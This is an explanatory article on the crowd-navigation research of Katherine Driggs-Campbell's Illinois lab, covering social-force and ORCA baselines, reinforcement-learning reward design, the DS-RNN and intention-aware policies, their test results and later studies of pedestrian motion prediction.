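# Katherine Driggs-Campbell's research on robots that move through crowds

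## Why crowds are hard for robots, and how the lab came to the problem

Robot crowd navigation means getting a mobile robot to its destination through people on foot without hitting them or getting in their way. Some of the first public trials took place in the late 1990s, when the tour-guide robots RHINO and MINERVA drove among museum visitors in Bonn and Washington. Katherine Driggs-Campbell, an electrical and computer engineer who leads the Human-Centered Autonomy Lab at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, has worked on the problem with her students since about 2020. Shuijing Liu, who earned a doctorate in the lab, is first author of its three main papers on the subject. In each, the team trains a robot in simulation by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and then tests it among real people.

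Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the lab's first paper on crowds, give two reasons why the task is hard. First, a robot crossing a busy hall can measure where people are and, less reliably, how fast they are moving, but not where they are going. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, included this limit in their mathematical model, in which others can observe an agent's position, velocity and radius but not its goal, preferred speed or heading. Second, people influence one another. If a man stops to greet a friend, the people behind him move to either side, and one of them may step into the robot's path even though the man was never near it.

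### Rules, forces and forecasts

One of the methods in use by 2020 came from physics. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, treated a walker as a particle whose acceleration is a sum of "social forces":

$$\frac{v^0\vec{e}-\vec{v}}{\tau} \;+\; \text{repulsion from people} \;+\; \text{repulsion from walls} \;+\; \text{attractions}$$

The first term pulls the walker's actual velocity $\vec{v}$ back towards the desired speed $v^0$ in the direction $\vec{e}$ of the goal, over a relaxation time $\tau$ of half a second. In the simulations, repulsion faded exponentially with distance, and anything outside the walker's field of view had half the effect. Attraction represents the pull of things like friends and shop windows. Even without attraction, simulated walkers on a ten-metre-wide path formed lanes by direction, and two groups meeting at a narrow door took turns,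 as real crowds do. Roboticists borrowed the model by using the same forces to steer the robot. The model is still a set of hand-picked formulas, and Kabir and Mysorewala (2025) judge it severely limited in crowded scenes with complex interactions in their survey of the field, *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*.

Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance, or ORCA, rules out the velocities that would make an agent collide with each of its neighbours. The agent then picks the remaining velocity closest to the one it would prefer, which points straight at its goal. The method is "reciprocal" because each of two agents on a collision course makes half of the correction and relies on the other for the rest. This is sensible among robots that all run the same rule, but a pedestrian looking at a phone may not make their half. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018),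 a different team from the 2016 one, tried ORCA on 500 simulated crossings in which the pedestrians avoided one another but did not react to the robot. They report that it "fails badly", because the robot made only its half of each correction and the pedestrians did not make theirs.

ORCA also uses only the present geometry and recomputes at every sensor update. Chen and colleagues at MIT show a run in which one agent pushes another onto a wide, inefficient arc.

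A robot can gain foresight by predicting everyone's path first and then planning its own path through the gaps. The usual starting point is a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, which here assumes that each person keeps a constant velocity apart from random accelerations. Without new measurements, the uncertainty grows with every step into the future:

$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\,\Sigma_t A^{\top} + F W F^{\top}$$

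Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the person's predicted position and velocity, $A$ carries it forward by one step, and the last term adds the uncertainty from random accelerations. A short way into the prediction, the ellipses that mark where each person might be have grown to cover the hall. The planner then rates every path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes an unnecessary detour, although a usable path exists. This is called the freezing robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) examines its cause at length.

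Trautman argued that more accurate predictions of people's movements, which several groups had tried, cannot be enough. A robot might have an exact forecast of each person's path, made as if the robot were not there. If a row of people walks towards it shoulder to shoulder, the forecast paths leave no gap, so the robot swerves around the whole row, even if the people would have parted to let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

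The forecast doesn't account for people making room for each other. Trautman therefore built a planner that predicts the robot's path and the people's paths jointly, so that each adjusts to the others, and tested it against alternatives in 488 runs through a Caltech dining hall at peak hours. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version did about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

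That is good evidence that cooperation matters, although it comes from a single dining hall. But building cooperation into the planner means planning jointly for the whole crowd, which takes heavy computation at every sensor update and requires a guess at each person's goal. It also makes the robot dependent on people's attention, since the robot will steer towards a predicted gap even though the people there may not have noticed it coming.

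### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning moves most of that computation out of the hall and into training. At each time step the robot observes a state: its own position, velocity and goal, and whatever it can measure of the people around it. It takes an action, here a velocity for the next fraction of a second, and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, in this work a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

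$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.35, so a robot earns less if it takes longer to reach the reward.

Designers state what they want through the reward. Chen and colleagues, who worked in Lausanne, gave 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, a small penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of someone, and 0 otherwise. When the MIT team first set out the problem, avoiding collisions was a constraint that any solution had to satisfy. The reward only penalizes collisions, so a policy can score well on average even if the robot occasionally hits someone.

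Both of these teams used Deep V-Learning, the usual learned method before 2020. It trains a network to estimate the value of a state, meaning the return the robot can expect from there on. Both teams first trained the network on examples generated with ORCA. The MIT team cut 500 ORCA trajectories into about 20,000 pairs of a state and its value, and the Lausanne team used 3,000 ORCA episodes. The robot then practises in simulation, taking some random actions to explore, and the results are used to correct the network's estimates. To choose a move, the robot considers a set of candidate velocities (80 in Lausanne, from five speeds and sixteen headings), works out which state each would lead to, and picks the one with the highest expected return.

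The MIT team reports that the method improved the time agents took to reach their goals by more than 26% over ORCA, the hand-written rule. One version of the Lausanne network completed every test in which pedestrians ignored the robot.

The hard part is predicting the next state, which depends on where people step, and so on intentions that the robot cannot observe. The MIT team assumed that everyone would briefly keep their recent velocity. The Lausanne team took the true next state from the simulator during training, which a robot among real people cannot do. *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds that the robot must look far enough ahead for the candidate states to differ by more than the noise in the network's estimates. Looking one second ahead worked in experiments, though there was little theory to support that choice. A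 pedestrian covers more than a metre in that time at 1.34 metres per second, the average desired walking speed in Helbing and Molnár's simulations.

Liu and colleagues at Illinois also objected that a network that starts from ORCA inherits ORCA's faults, and that later training has trouble removing them. The MIT team had already answered a similar objection. They said that the first stage learns how long the trip to the goal takes from each state, rather than copying ORCA's movements, and that a robot that chooses its moves by that estimate sometimes finds shorter paths than ORCA did. Both claims may be true, because a few better paths do not show that the faults are gone. Finding out how much a network inherits would require comparing it with a policy that never started from ORCA.

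The Illinois papers train such policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed at OpenAI and described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect experience and adjusting the network to make actions that turned out better than expected more likely. It clips the objective to discourage large changes in any one round. The robot can then choose a move without a model of people's next steps.

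The Illinois simulator still uses ORCA to move its pedestrians, as the Lausanne one does. Even a policy that never imitates ORCA therefore learns what people do from simulated crowds that follow it.

The lab's designs repeatedly use two network components, recurrent networks and attention. A recurrent network carries a memory from one time step to the next, so its output can depend on how people have been moving as well as where they are now. Attention weights each person or interaction by its importance to the decision, so a fast walker on a crossing path can count for more than someone closer who is walking away.

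### From drivers to pedestrians

Driggs-Campbell studied cars before she turned to pedestrians. She earned her doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 with a thesis, *Tools for Trustworthy Autonomy*, that is largely about drivers. It argues that robots will fit into society only if people can predict and trust them, and that engineers need accurate models of the humans involved. One of its main tools is the empirical reachable set, which uses data to estimate where a car with a human driver may go within a given time. A set that covered everything physically possible would be safe but nearly useless, for much the same reason that swollen ellipses stop a robot in a hall. Data on how people actually drive can shrink the set. Driggs-Campbell tested her models and control schemes on people in a motion simulator.

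She then spent a year and a half at Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher. Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues presented *People as Sensors* (2017) at a robotics conference in 2018. The paper treats another driver's braking or accelerating as evidence about a pedestrian the car's own sensors cannot see. The data came from five people who each drove in a simulator for about an hour.

She moved to Illinois in January 2019. That March, Driggs-Campbell (2019) wrote in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, the abstract of a talk on self-driving cars, that people "tend to defy expected behaviors" and break many of the standard assumptions of robotics. ORCA's reciprocity is one such assumption. On *Interests*, an older page of her website, she proposes models that imitate what people do well, with safety guarantees to make up for what people do badly. She also writes there that open concerns make learned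 decision-making "unreliable for safety critical systems", and describes work on stress tests in which an algorithm searches a simulation for the most likely failure.

The lab's first crowd policy, DS-RNN, followed in 2020. In February 2022, Driggs-Campbell received money for a longer programme through a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's grant for promising young faculty. In her CV, she lists the award, titled "Uncovering Structure in Human-Robot Systems for Trajectory Prediction and Crowd Navigation", at $500,236 over five years, with a $100,000 supplement for work on robots in warehouses.

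Schmitt (2022) described the plan in a university article, *Driggs-Campbell earns NSF CAREER research funding to enhance collaborative robotics*. The group would first represent a crowd as a graph whose links show how agents influence one another, and then combine predictions of people's paths with the robot's navigation. Driggs-Campbell told Schmitt that people move smoothly because they have an intuition about where others are about to go, and that she wanted robots to have the same intuition. She also spoke of "guaranteeing reliable performance even in the presence of erratic human behavior".

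That second aim is much harder to meet with the methods in this section. Training by reward can make collisions rare in simulated crowds, but PPO provides no proof of how a robot will behave in a crowd it has not encountered. Driggs-Campbell relied mainly on trials to address this. She said it was very important to the group to evaluate its work on real robots, and she planned experiments in farming, manufacturing and transport.

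By 2024, the group's interests had broadened. Liu's (2024) dissertation, *Learning Structured Interaction Models for Robot Navigation in Human Environments*, which Driggs-Campbell supervised and the National Science Foundation helped fund, has chapters on cars at T-intersections, pedestrian crowds, and a talking guide robot for people with visual impairments.

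## 2020–2021: learning to cross a crowd without copying an expert

In November 2020, the Illinois team posted a crowd navigation policy called DS-RNN, short for decentralized structural recurrent neural network, and presented it in 2021 at ICRA, a robotics conference. The network learned entirely by trial and error in a simulator, without ORCA trajectories to imitate or a model of where people will step next. "Decentralized" means that each agent decides for itself, so the robot has no access to anyone else's plans.

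At each time step, the network receives the robot's own position, velocity, goal, maximum speed, heading and radius, but only a position for each person. Earlier learned policies also used people's velocities and radii. Liu left these out because a real robot has trouble measuring them accurately. A single position doesn't show whether someone is approaching, so the network needs a memory of earlier positions.

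### A graph and three recurrent networks

The design starts from a graph in which every agent is a node. A spatial edge joins two agents at the same moment, and a temporal edge joins an agent to itself one time step later. The team then kept only the robot's spatial edge to each person and its own temporal edge, which removed every link between pedestrians. Liu justifies this in a footnote, where she reports that a network built from the complete graph performed very similarly.

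Structural RNN, an existing method, turns a graph of this kind into a set of recurrent networks, one for each type of edge or node. Other researchers had used it on recorded data to track people and predict their paths. The Illinois team used it to choose a robot's actions. On their project page, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021) summarize the result as three recurrent networks and an attention module.

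The spatial network follows each robot–human pair. For person $i$ it takes the vector $x_i^t$ between the person and the robot, transforms it, and combines it with what it has stored about that pair:

$$h_i^t = \mathrm{RNN}\big(h_i^{t-1},\, f(x_i^t)\big)$$

All pairs share one set of weights, but each has its own memory $h_i$. A crowd of 20 therefore needs no more weights than a crowd of five. After a few steps, $h_i$ can reflect that a man is approaching from the left.

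The temporal network does the same with the robot's own velocity. Its memory, $h_R$, summarizes how the robot has been moving.

Attention then decides how much each person should count. Learned matrices turn each $h_i$ into a vector $q_i$, and turn $h_R$ into a vector $k$ of the same length $d$. The product of the two gives person $i$ a score, and an exponential formula converts the scores of all $n$ people into weights that add up to 1:

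$$s_i = \frac{n}{\sqrt{d}}\; q_i\cdot k, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose three people have scaled scores $s_i$ of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The module multiplies each person's memory by their weight and adds up the results. The highest-scoring person here counts about seven times as much as the lowest-scoring one.

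The factor $n$ is unusual, since standard attention only divides by $\sqrt{d}$. Without $n$, the same three people would have weights of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. The factor exaggerates differences between people, especially in larger crowds, which probably helps one important walker still affect the average when there are twenty people.

In one crowded scene that Chen and colleagues show, their attention network gave the most weight to the person most likely to come close in the next few steps, rather than to the person nearest at the time.

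Finally, the node network combines the weighted sum with $h_R$, the robot's full state, and its own memory. It outputs the robot's next velocity and an estimate of the future return, which the training algorithm, PPO, requires. PPO adjusts all three networks and the attention module together, so the robot learns whom to attend to and how to move from the same reward. The team ran twelve copies of the simulator in parallel and trained for ten million time steps.

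### What the robot earns and loses

With $d_t$ as the gap in metres between the robot and the nearest person, and $g_t$ as the distance to the goal, the reward at each step is:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}-20 & \text{if the robot hits someone}\\ 2.5\,(d_t-0.25) & \text{if } 0<d_t<0.25\\ 10 & \text{if the robot reaches its goal}\\ 2\,(g_{t-1}-g_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the robot passes 5 centimetres from someone, it receives 2.5 × (0.05 − 0.25), or −0.5, a penalty equal in size to the reward for moving a quarter of a metre closer to its goal. At 20 centimetres the penalty shrinks to 0.125. The robot receives a penalty at every step it spends within 25 centimetres of someone, and in those steps it gets no reward for progress towards the goal.

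The last line rewards progress because an untrained robot would earn the +10 too rarely to learn from it alone. It also doesn't penalize detours. A robot that backs away by a metre loses 2 and regains it when it returns, so a robot that starts eight metres from its goal collects about 16 by any route that keeps clear of people. Discounting and the time limit on each episode encourage the robot to hurry.

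In Illinois, the penalty for hitting someone is twice the reward for arriving, compared with a quarter of it in Lausanne. Even so, the robot can find a collision worth risking. Suppose it is stuck four metres from its goal, and getting there would earn about 8 for progress and 10 for arrival. If its only alternative were to stand still until time ran out, then, leaving discounting aside, pressing on would bring a higher expected reward unless the risk of a collision were above roughly 47%. A robot can usually wait or go round, so the choice is rarely that stark, but the rewards that discourage freezing also encourage some risk-taking.

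### Pedestrians who ignore the robot

The team adapted the simulator that Chen and colleagues had built. The robot and the pedestrians are discs on a 12-metre by 12-metre plane. ORCA controls the pedestrians, whose maximum speeds and sizes vary at random. They occasionally change destination, and they head for a new one when they arrive, which keeps the crowd moving.

The pedestrians avoid one another but do not react to the robot, so the robot has to do all the avoiding itself. Liu used this invisible robot setting to rule out "an extremely aggressive policy." If pedestrians following ORCA could detect the robot, they would reliably do their half of the avoiding, and the reward would teach the robot to drive straight at its goal and let people move out of the way.

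Chen and colleagues had tested their methods with pedestrians who ignored the robot and with pedestrians who reacted to it. ORCA, used as the robot's controller, succeeded in 43% of runs in the first setting and 99% in the second, although in the second it also had an extra 10-centimetre margin. The learned policies depended much less on the setting. The success rate of the MIT team's network rose from 78% to 94%, and the Lausanne networks succeeded in 99% or 100% of runs in both. Making the robot invisible to pedestrians therefore puts ORCA at a disadvantage, and all six DS-RNN tests do this.

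The setting also limits what the policy can learn. During training, nobody slows down to let the robot through, so it cannot learn that people sometimes do. Trautman's dining-hall experiments had suggested that this kind of cooperation makes dense crowds passable. The robot also can't learn to signal its intentions, for instance by turning early to show which side it will pass on, because no simulated pedestrian would respond.

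The tests also cannot measure how robots and people adapt to each other. A robot that makes a real person jump aside has behaved badly even if it touches no one, but the tests cannot detect this because the simulated pedestrians ignore the robot. A high success rate in this simulator means that the robot is good at dodging people who pay no attention to it. That skill is useful around someone looking at a phone, but it covers only part of what happens when a robot and a person meet in a corridor.

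### Six tests

The team tested DS-RNN under six conditions, with 500 unseen episodes in each. Three of them place the robot among five moving people, who start on a circle with a radius of six metres, and give it a field of view of 90°, 180° or 360°. The robot assumes that anyone out of view keeps moving at their last observed velocity. The other three conditions give the robot a full view of 10, 15 or 20 people, some of whom stand still in circular groups while the rest walk around. Liu designed these crowds to reveal whether a policy freezes.

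The competing methods include two hand-written ones, ORCA and the social force model. Three others use Deep V-Learning: CADRL (the MIT team's network from 2016), OM-SARL (the Lausanne network), and Relational Graph Learning (RGL), which represents the crowd as a graph and predicts people's movements before choosing an action. All the learned methods were trained with the DS-RNN reward.

The last method compared with DS-RNN is an ablation, a version of the system with one feature removed to test how much that feature matters. The team built this version, called RNN+Attn, by adding a single recurrent network to the end of OM-SARL and training the result with PPO, using the same settings as for DS-RNN.

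DS-RNN succeeded more often than RNN+Attn in all six conditions, and it collided and ran out of time less often. Among the standing groups, ORCA and the social force model often ran out of time, and increasingly so as the number of people grew, which Liu takes as a sign of freezing. The three Deep V-Learning methods also had many timeouts there. The dissertation shows these rates in charts and tabulates the average navigation times, in seconds:

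| Condition | DS-RNN | RNN+Attn | RGL | OM-SARL | CADRL | Social force | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° view | 11.83 | 16.57 | 9.54 | 18.32 | 30.84 | 20.86 | 9.12 |
| 180° view | 10.99 | 14.00 | 9.48 | 13.70 | 27.54 | 24.28 | 9.96 |
| 360° view | 11.79 | 10.96 | 9.59 | 21.04 | 33.46 | 23.96 | 10.40 |
| 10 people | 13.51 | 16.01 | 13.22 | 27.25 | 32.62 | 24.60 | 15.94 |
| 15 people | 15.64 | 21.31 | 14.75 | 23.79 | 36.81 | 30.26 | 19.09 |
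| 20 people | 15.52 | 25.55 | 16.44 | 29.24 | 41.75 | 31.12 | 19.66 |

With 20 people, DS-RNN was the fastest method, beating ORCA by four seconds. But ORCA was faster than DS-RNN in all three field-of-view tests, and RNN+Attn was slightly faster with a 360° view of five people. RGL was faster than DS-RNN in every condition except the one with 20 people, so Liu's claim that DS-RNN and RNN+Attn beat the Deep V-Learning methods "in all metrics" can't include navigation time.

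However, these averages cover only successful runs. A method that gets through when the way is clear and times out when it isn't will have a short average time, because its hard cases are left out. A fast time therefore means little without the success rate, and ORCA's times in particular may make it look better than it is.

The ablation is the most informative comparison, but it doesn't isolate why DS-RNN does better than RNN+Attn. Liu attributes the advantage to the way DS-RNN divides the problem, so that each recurrent network receives only the information relevant to its part. But the advantage could also come from greater capacity, since DS-RNN has two more recurrent networks, or from the order of operations. RNN+Attn weights people by their current state and adds memory afterwards, while DS-RNN builds up a memory of each person first and so can weight them by how they have been moving.

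Liu blames the timeouts of the Deep V-Learning methods on faults inherited from ORCA, the expert they copied, but this explanation has a similar problem. RNN+Attn, which never copied ORCA, did better than OM-SARL in the crowds with standing groups, but it also had a recurrent memory that OM-SARL lacked and a different training algorithm. To test the explanation properly, the team would have had to train the same network with PPO twice, once from scratch and once after a start on ORCA examples. The results do show that a policy can learn to cross these crowds without an expert to copy, which was less obvious in 2020 than it may seem now.

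### On a real robot

The team then ran the trained policy on a TurtleBot 2i, a small wheeled research robot. A depth camera and two standard vision programs, one to detect people and one to track them, supplied pedestrians' positions, while a separate camera tracked the robot's location. A remote computer ran the vision software and the policy. The simulated robot can move in any direction without turning, but a TurtleBot has to turn before it can go sideways. The team's public code, *CrowdNav DSRNN*, includes trained weights for both kinds of movement.

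A video shows the robot reaching its goals and keeping its distance from the people around it. The demonstration has no reported success rate or comparison with another method, but it shows that the policy can run on affordable hardware with imperfect measurements. The camera's field of view was about 69°, narrower than any in the simulated tests. Liu acknowledges that noise in the measured positions also made the robot behave differently from the simulated one.

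Another limit Liu lists is that each trained model works with a fixed total number of people, even though the spatial network can share its weights among any number of pairs. In a real hall, the number changes as people come and go.

DS-RNN also ignores people's influence on one another, because its pruned graph leaves it out. The footnote about the complete graph suggested that this hardly mattered, but the test crowds may have hidden the effect. *Crowd-Aware Mobile Robot Navigation Based on Improved Decentralized Structured RNN* (2023), a follow-up from China West Normal University, argues that the standing groups are indistinguishable from fixed obstacles, and its own tests use more moving people. Liu's dissertation makes a similar point about earlier work: researchers had mostly tested in sparse crowds, or in dense ones where few people moved, and in such crowds a network loses little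 by leaving out human–human interactions.

DS-RNN still does not explicitly predict where people will go, although it retains information about where they have been. Its reward penalizes the robot for being close to a person's current position but not for standing where that person is about to walk. As a result, Liu writes, the robot may still cut in front of people.

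## 2022–2023: keeping out of the paths people are about to take

The lab's second crowd policy penalizes the robot for cutting in front of people. Unlike DS-RNN, the network in Liu, Chang and colleagues' *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (2022, presented at ICRA 2023) processes people's influence on one another and uses a forecast of where each person will be over the next five time steps. "Intention" refers to these few predicted positions, since the policy never estimates anyone's final destination. The forecast reaches 1.25 seconds ahead, based on the quarter-second time step that Li and Garcke report for the same simulator in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026).

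### When one person pushes another into the way

Liu and colleagues give the example of two pedestrians, A and B. A walks aggressively and forces B to turn towards the front of the robot, which then has to respond to B. DS-RNN only has links between the robot and each person, so it can do little until B starts to turn. A network that also processes the link between A and B could respond sooner.

The team processed robot–human and human–human links separately because the robot controls only its own movements. Its interactions with people therefore affect its decision directly, while interactions between people affect it indirectly. Relational Graph Learning, a method the lab had compared with DS-RNN, included links between people but processed both kinds in the same way.

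The new network applies human–human attention first. For each person, it takes the current position and five predicted positions, and scores how much every other visible person matters to that person. The scores use the standard attention formula, without DS-RNN's extra factor $n$. The network then replaces each person's description with a weighted mix of everyone's, so B's description now contains information about A. Robot–human attention weights these new descriptions by their importance to the robot and adds them up. A recurrent network combines the sum with the robot's state and its own memory of earlier steps, and outputs a velocity.

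Unlike DS-RNN, the new network keeps no separate memory of each person. It probably doesn't need one because the predicted positions already show each person's direction and speed.

The team also changed how the network handles people out of view. DS-RNN filled their places with dummy values, which distorted the corrections made to the attention module during training. The new network uses a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks who is visible, to give everyone else no weight. According to Liu and colleagues, this makes training faster and more stable.

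### A penalty for being in the way

The forecasts come from a separate network, the Gumbel Social Transformer (GST), which Driggs-Campbell and others published earlier. The team trained it on paths recorded in the simulator, then kept it fixed while training the policy, because training both together was unstable. Any other predictor can take its place.

At each time step, the simulator checks whether the robot overlaps any of the predicted positions. If it overlaps the place where person $i$ should be $k$ steps from now, the penalty is 20, the same as for a collision, divided by $2^k$:

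$$r_{\text{pred}}=\min_{i}\;\min_{k=1,\dots,5}\left(\mathbb{1}_i^{t+k}\,\frac{-20}{2^k}\right)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}_i^{t+k}$ is 1 if there is an overlap and 0 otherwise. The penalties for the five steps are −10, −5, −2.5, −1.25 and −0.625. Because the formula takes the minimum, only the largest penalty counts. If the robot is standing where one person will be in two steps and another will be in four, it loses 5 rather than the sum, 6.25.

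The simulator adds this penalty to the reward for progress, which is still 2 per metre. At its top speed of one metre per second, the robot covers a quarter of a metre in a time step and earns 0.5, which is less than even the mildest penalty. The penalty for spending a single time step where someone is about to walk is 10, as large as the reward for reaching the goal. Going round only takes more time, as it did with DS-RNN, so the reward favours the longer route.

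The check compares the robot's current position with people's future positions. A robot that crosses someone's path five steps ahead of them loses 0.625, even if it is well clear by the time they arrive. The reward therefore discourages cutting in front of people as well as hitting them.

### The harder test

The team introduced two measures of politeness. The intrusion time ratio is the share of time steps in which the robot overlaps a position that someone will actually occupy within the next five steps, averaged over all episodes. Social distance is the average distance between the robot and the nearest person during those intrusions.

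The new policy's low intrusion ratio is partly a sign that training worked, because training penalizes almost the same quantity, using predicted positions instead of true ones. ORCA and DS-RNN have no such penalty. The ratio also works best in a simulator where pedestrians ignore the robot. If a real person stopped short to let the robot pass, the ratio would not count an intrusion, because the person would never reach the spot the robot crossed.

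The main test put up to 20 people in the 12-metre square, all of them moving. They had different sizes and top speeds, and sometimes changed destination on the way. The robot could detect people only within five metres, whereas earlier studies had assumed an unlimited range. An easier test gave everyone the same size and top speed and left out the sudden changes of destination. The team trained each learned method for 20 million time steps and tested every method on 500 new episodes. Times and path lengths cover successful runs only:

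| Method | Success (%) | Time (s) | Path (m) | Intrusion time ratio (%) | Social distance (m) | Success in easier test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy | 89 | 15.03 | 21.31 | 4.18 | 0.44 | 94 |
| With constant-velocity prediction | 87 | 14.03 | 20.14 | 7.00 | 0.42 | 94 |
| With true future positions | 90 | 16.03 | 22.82 | 1.70 | 0.47 | 94 |
| Without human–human attention | 77 | 12.96 | 18.43 | 8.24 | 0.40 | 82 |
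| Without prediction | 67 | 16.82 | 20.19 | 16.13 | 0.37 | 82 |
| ORCA | 69 | 14.77 | 17.67 | 19.61 | 0.38 | 78 |
| DS-RNN | 64 | 16.31 | 19.63 | 23.91 | 0.34 | 67 |
| Social force | 29 | 20.28 | 15.93 | 17.68 | 0.37 | 34 |

DS-RNN, the lab's first policy, did worse than ORCA in both tests. The five-point gap in the harder test is too small to prove that ORCA is better, but DS-RNN had clearly lost its advantage. Nobody stood in groups this time, and DS-RNN was in someone's way almost a quarter of the time.

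Replacing human–human attention with ordinary network layers lowered the success rate by 12 points in each test, far more than chance would explain. The DS-RNN paper's footnoted finding that links between pedestrians made little difference therefore doesn't hold for these crowds. Liu and colleagues go further, concluding that human–human attention helps with or without prediction. The easier test supports this, but in the harder one the version with attention but no prediction succeeded in 67% of episodes, slightly less often than ORCA. Human–human attention seems to help most when the network also receives predictions of where people are heading.

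Prediction raised the success rate by 22 points in the harder test. The version without prediction received no forecasts and also trained without the penalty for entering predicted positions, so the table can't show how much each difference contributed to the gain.

Politeness also made the robot's paths longer. In the harder test, the full policy travelled 3.6 metres further than ORCA on average, and the version that knew people's true future positions went further still. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which penalizes short but impolite routes. Some of the extra distance was outside the crowd. The simulator has no boundary, and Li and Garcke found that the constant-velocity version left the 12-metre square in 16.1% of its successful runs, compared with 31.8% for ORCA. Going round a crowd is often sensible, but a robot in a corridor couldn't do it, so these success rates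 partly depend on free space that a building may not have.

### Does a better forecast help?

The constant-velocity predictor assumes that everyone will keep moving straight ahead at their current speed. It takes one line of arithmetic, yet the policy that used it succeeded in 87% of 500 episodes, compared with 89% for the policy that used GST. The standard error of the difference is about two percentage points, so chance could easily account for the gap. In the easier test, both versions scored 94%.

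Liu and colleagues explain that ORCA pedestrians tend to walk in straight lines when nobody is near, which suits the simple predictor. The fall in intrusions from 7.00% to 4.18% suggests that GST did help the robot keep out of people's paths. But even perfect forecasts raised the success rate only to 90%, so most of the remaining failures must have some other cause.

*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison, because it used the same kind of simulation and built on the lab's network. Its method estimates how wrong each forecast is likely to be, draws a margin of that size around the predicted position, and limits how far the robot may intrude into the margins during an episode. Over three training runs, it succeeded in 96.93% of episodes with GST forecasts and 96.03% with constant-velocity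 forecasts, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. The lab's policy, retrained three times, averaged 86.11%, so most of the episodes it failed could have been completed.

The error margins explain only part of the result. A version without them, trained with a simpler reward and other changed settings, already reached 92.67%. It received GST's forecasts, but its reward did not penalize entering predicted positions, and it intruded more often than the lab's policy.

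*SoNIC* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, also separately tested a penalty for intrusions. Adding the penalty to a network that already received forecasts and error estimates cut the intrusion ratio from 8.81% to 6.68%, while the success rate barely changed, from 94.08% to 94.91%. This suggests that the forecasts helped the robot get through the crowd and the penalty mainly kept it out of people's way.

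These results all come from simulated pedestrians. Real people turn and hesitate more, which ought to favour a learned predictor. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, tested this with a self-balancing robot and up to three people in a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres. When people walked naturally, the best learned forecasts were off by an average of 0.26 metres, and constant-velocity forecasts by 0.39. They found no statistically significant difference in how close the robot came to people or how soon it arrived. They ran only 10 to 20 trials for each method and condition, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Participants also said informally that the robot felt safer and more predictable with the learned forecasts.

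A much larger experiment also found little benefit from more accurate forecasts. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Participants worked in teams of two, building towers of blocks at small tables while a robot drove between them. The robot's planner stayed the same, but its forecasts came from five different models, one of which ignored people entirely. Lower prediction error didn't make the teams more productive, and it had no significant relationship with reported workload or discomfort. People did move more smoothly when the forecasts were more accurate.

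The researchers attribute the weak link partly to the field's measure of error, the average distance between predicted and actual positions. Of two forecasts with the same average error, one may do no harm, while the other may underestimate someone's speed, so that the robot tries to pass in front of them and ends up blocking their path.

Stratton and colleagues also found that participants did less than the robot to avoid collisions. In Michigan, where the robot was small, participants on average did nothing to avoid it and tended to keep approaching. The lab's assumption that pedestrians ignore the robot is more realistic than it sounds in such a tight space.

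Some evidence also supports learned prediction. Samavi, Lem and colleagues (2025), in *SICNav-Diffusion*, forecast everyone's movements jointly, so that the predicted paths were consistent with each other, and refined the forecasts while planning the robot's own path. In 500 simulated runs along a narrow corridor, their method always succeeded and took 6.8 seconds on average. With a constant-velocity forecast, the same planner succeeded in 95% of runs and took 8.9 seconds. They also made 240 runs with a real robot. When two or three people were present, the robot reached its goal sooner with the joint forecasts than with the constant-velocity one, and pushed people less far off their direct routes. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* reports a smaller benefit in ten tests from 2025: a learned predictor made the robot's movements smoother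 with one pedestrian and with three, but not with two.

Even in the experiments by Samavi and colleagues, the predictor that produced the best navigation did not always have the lowest prediction error. A robot benefits from some idea of where people are going. Whether it needs more than a straight-line forecast depends on how people move, how the planner uses the forecast, and what kinds of errors the forecast contains.

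### People the robot cannot see

The intention-aware policy does not account for people who are out of view. *Occlusion-Aware Crowd Navigation Using People as Sensors* (Mun et al., 2022), a companion paper the lab wrote with Masha Itkina of Stanford, describes a method by which a robot tries to infer where they are from how visible pedestrians move. If a pedestrian suddenly slows down or swerves, someone may be hidden nearby. Driggs-Campbell had earlier helped to test the same idea on drivers.

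The robot draws a grid map of its surroundings and marks the areas it cannot see as unknown. During training, one network compresses the complete map into a short list of numbers. A second network receives only the partial maps from the last second and learns to produce the same numbers, which it can do only by using clues in people's movements. The policy is trained at the same time and takes those numbers as input.

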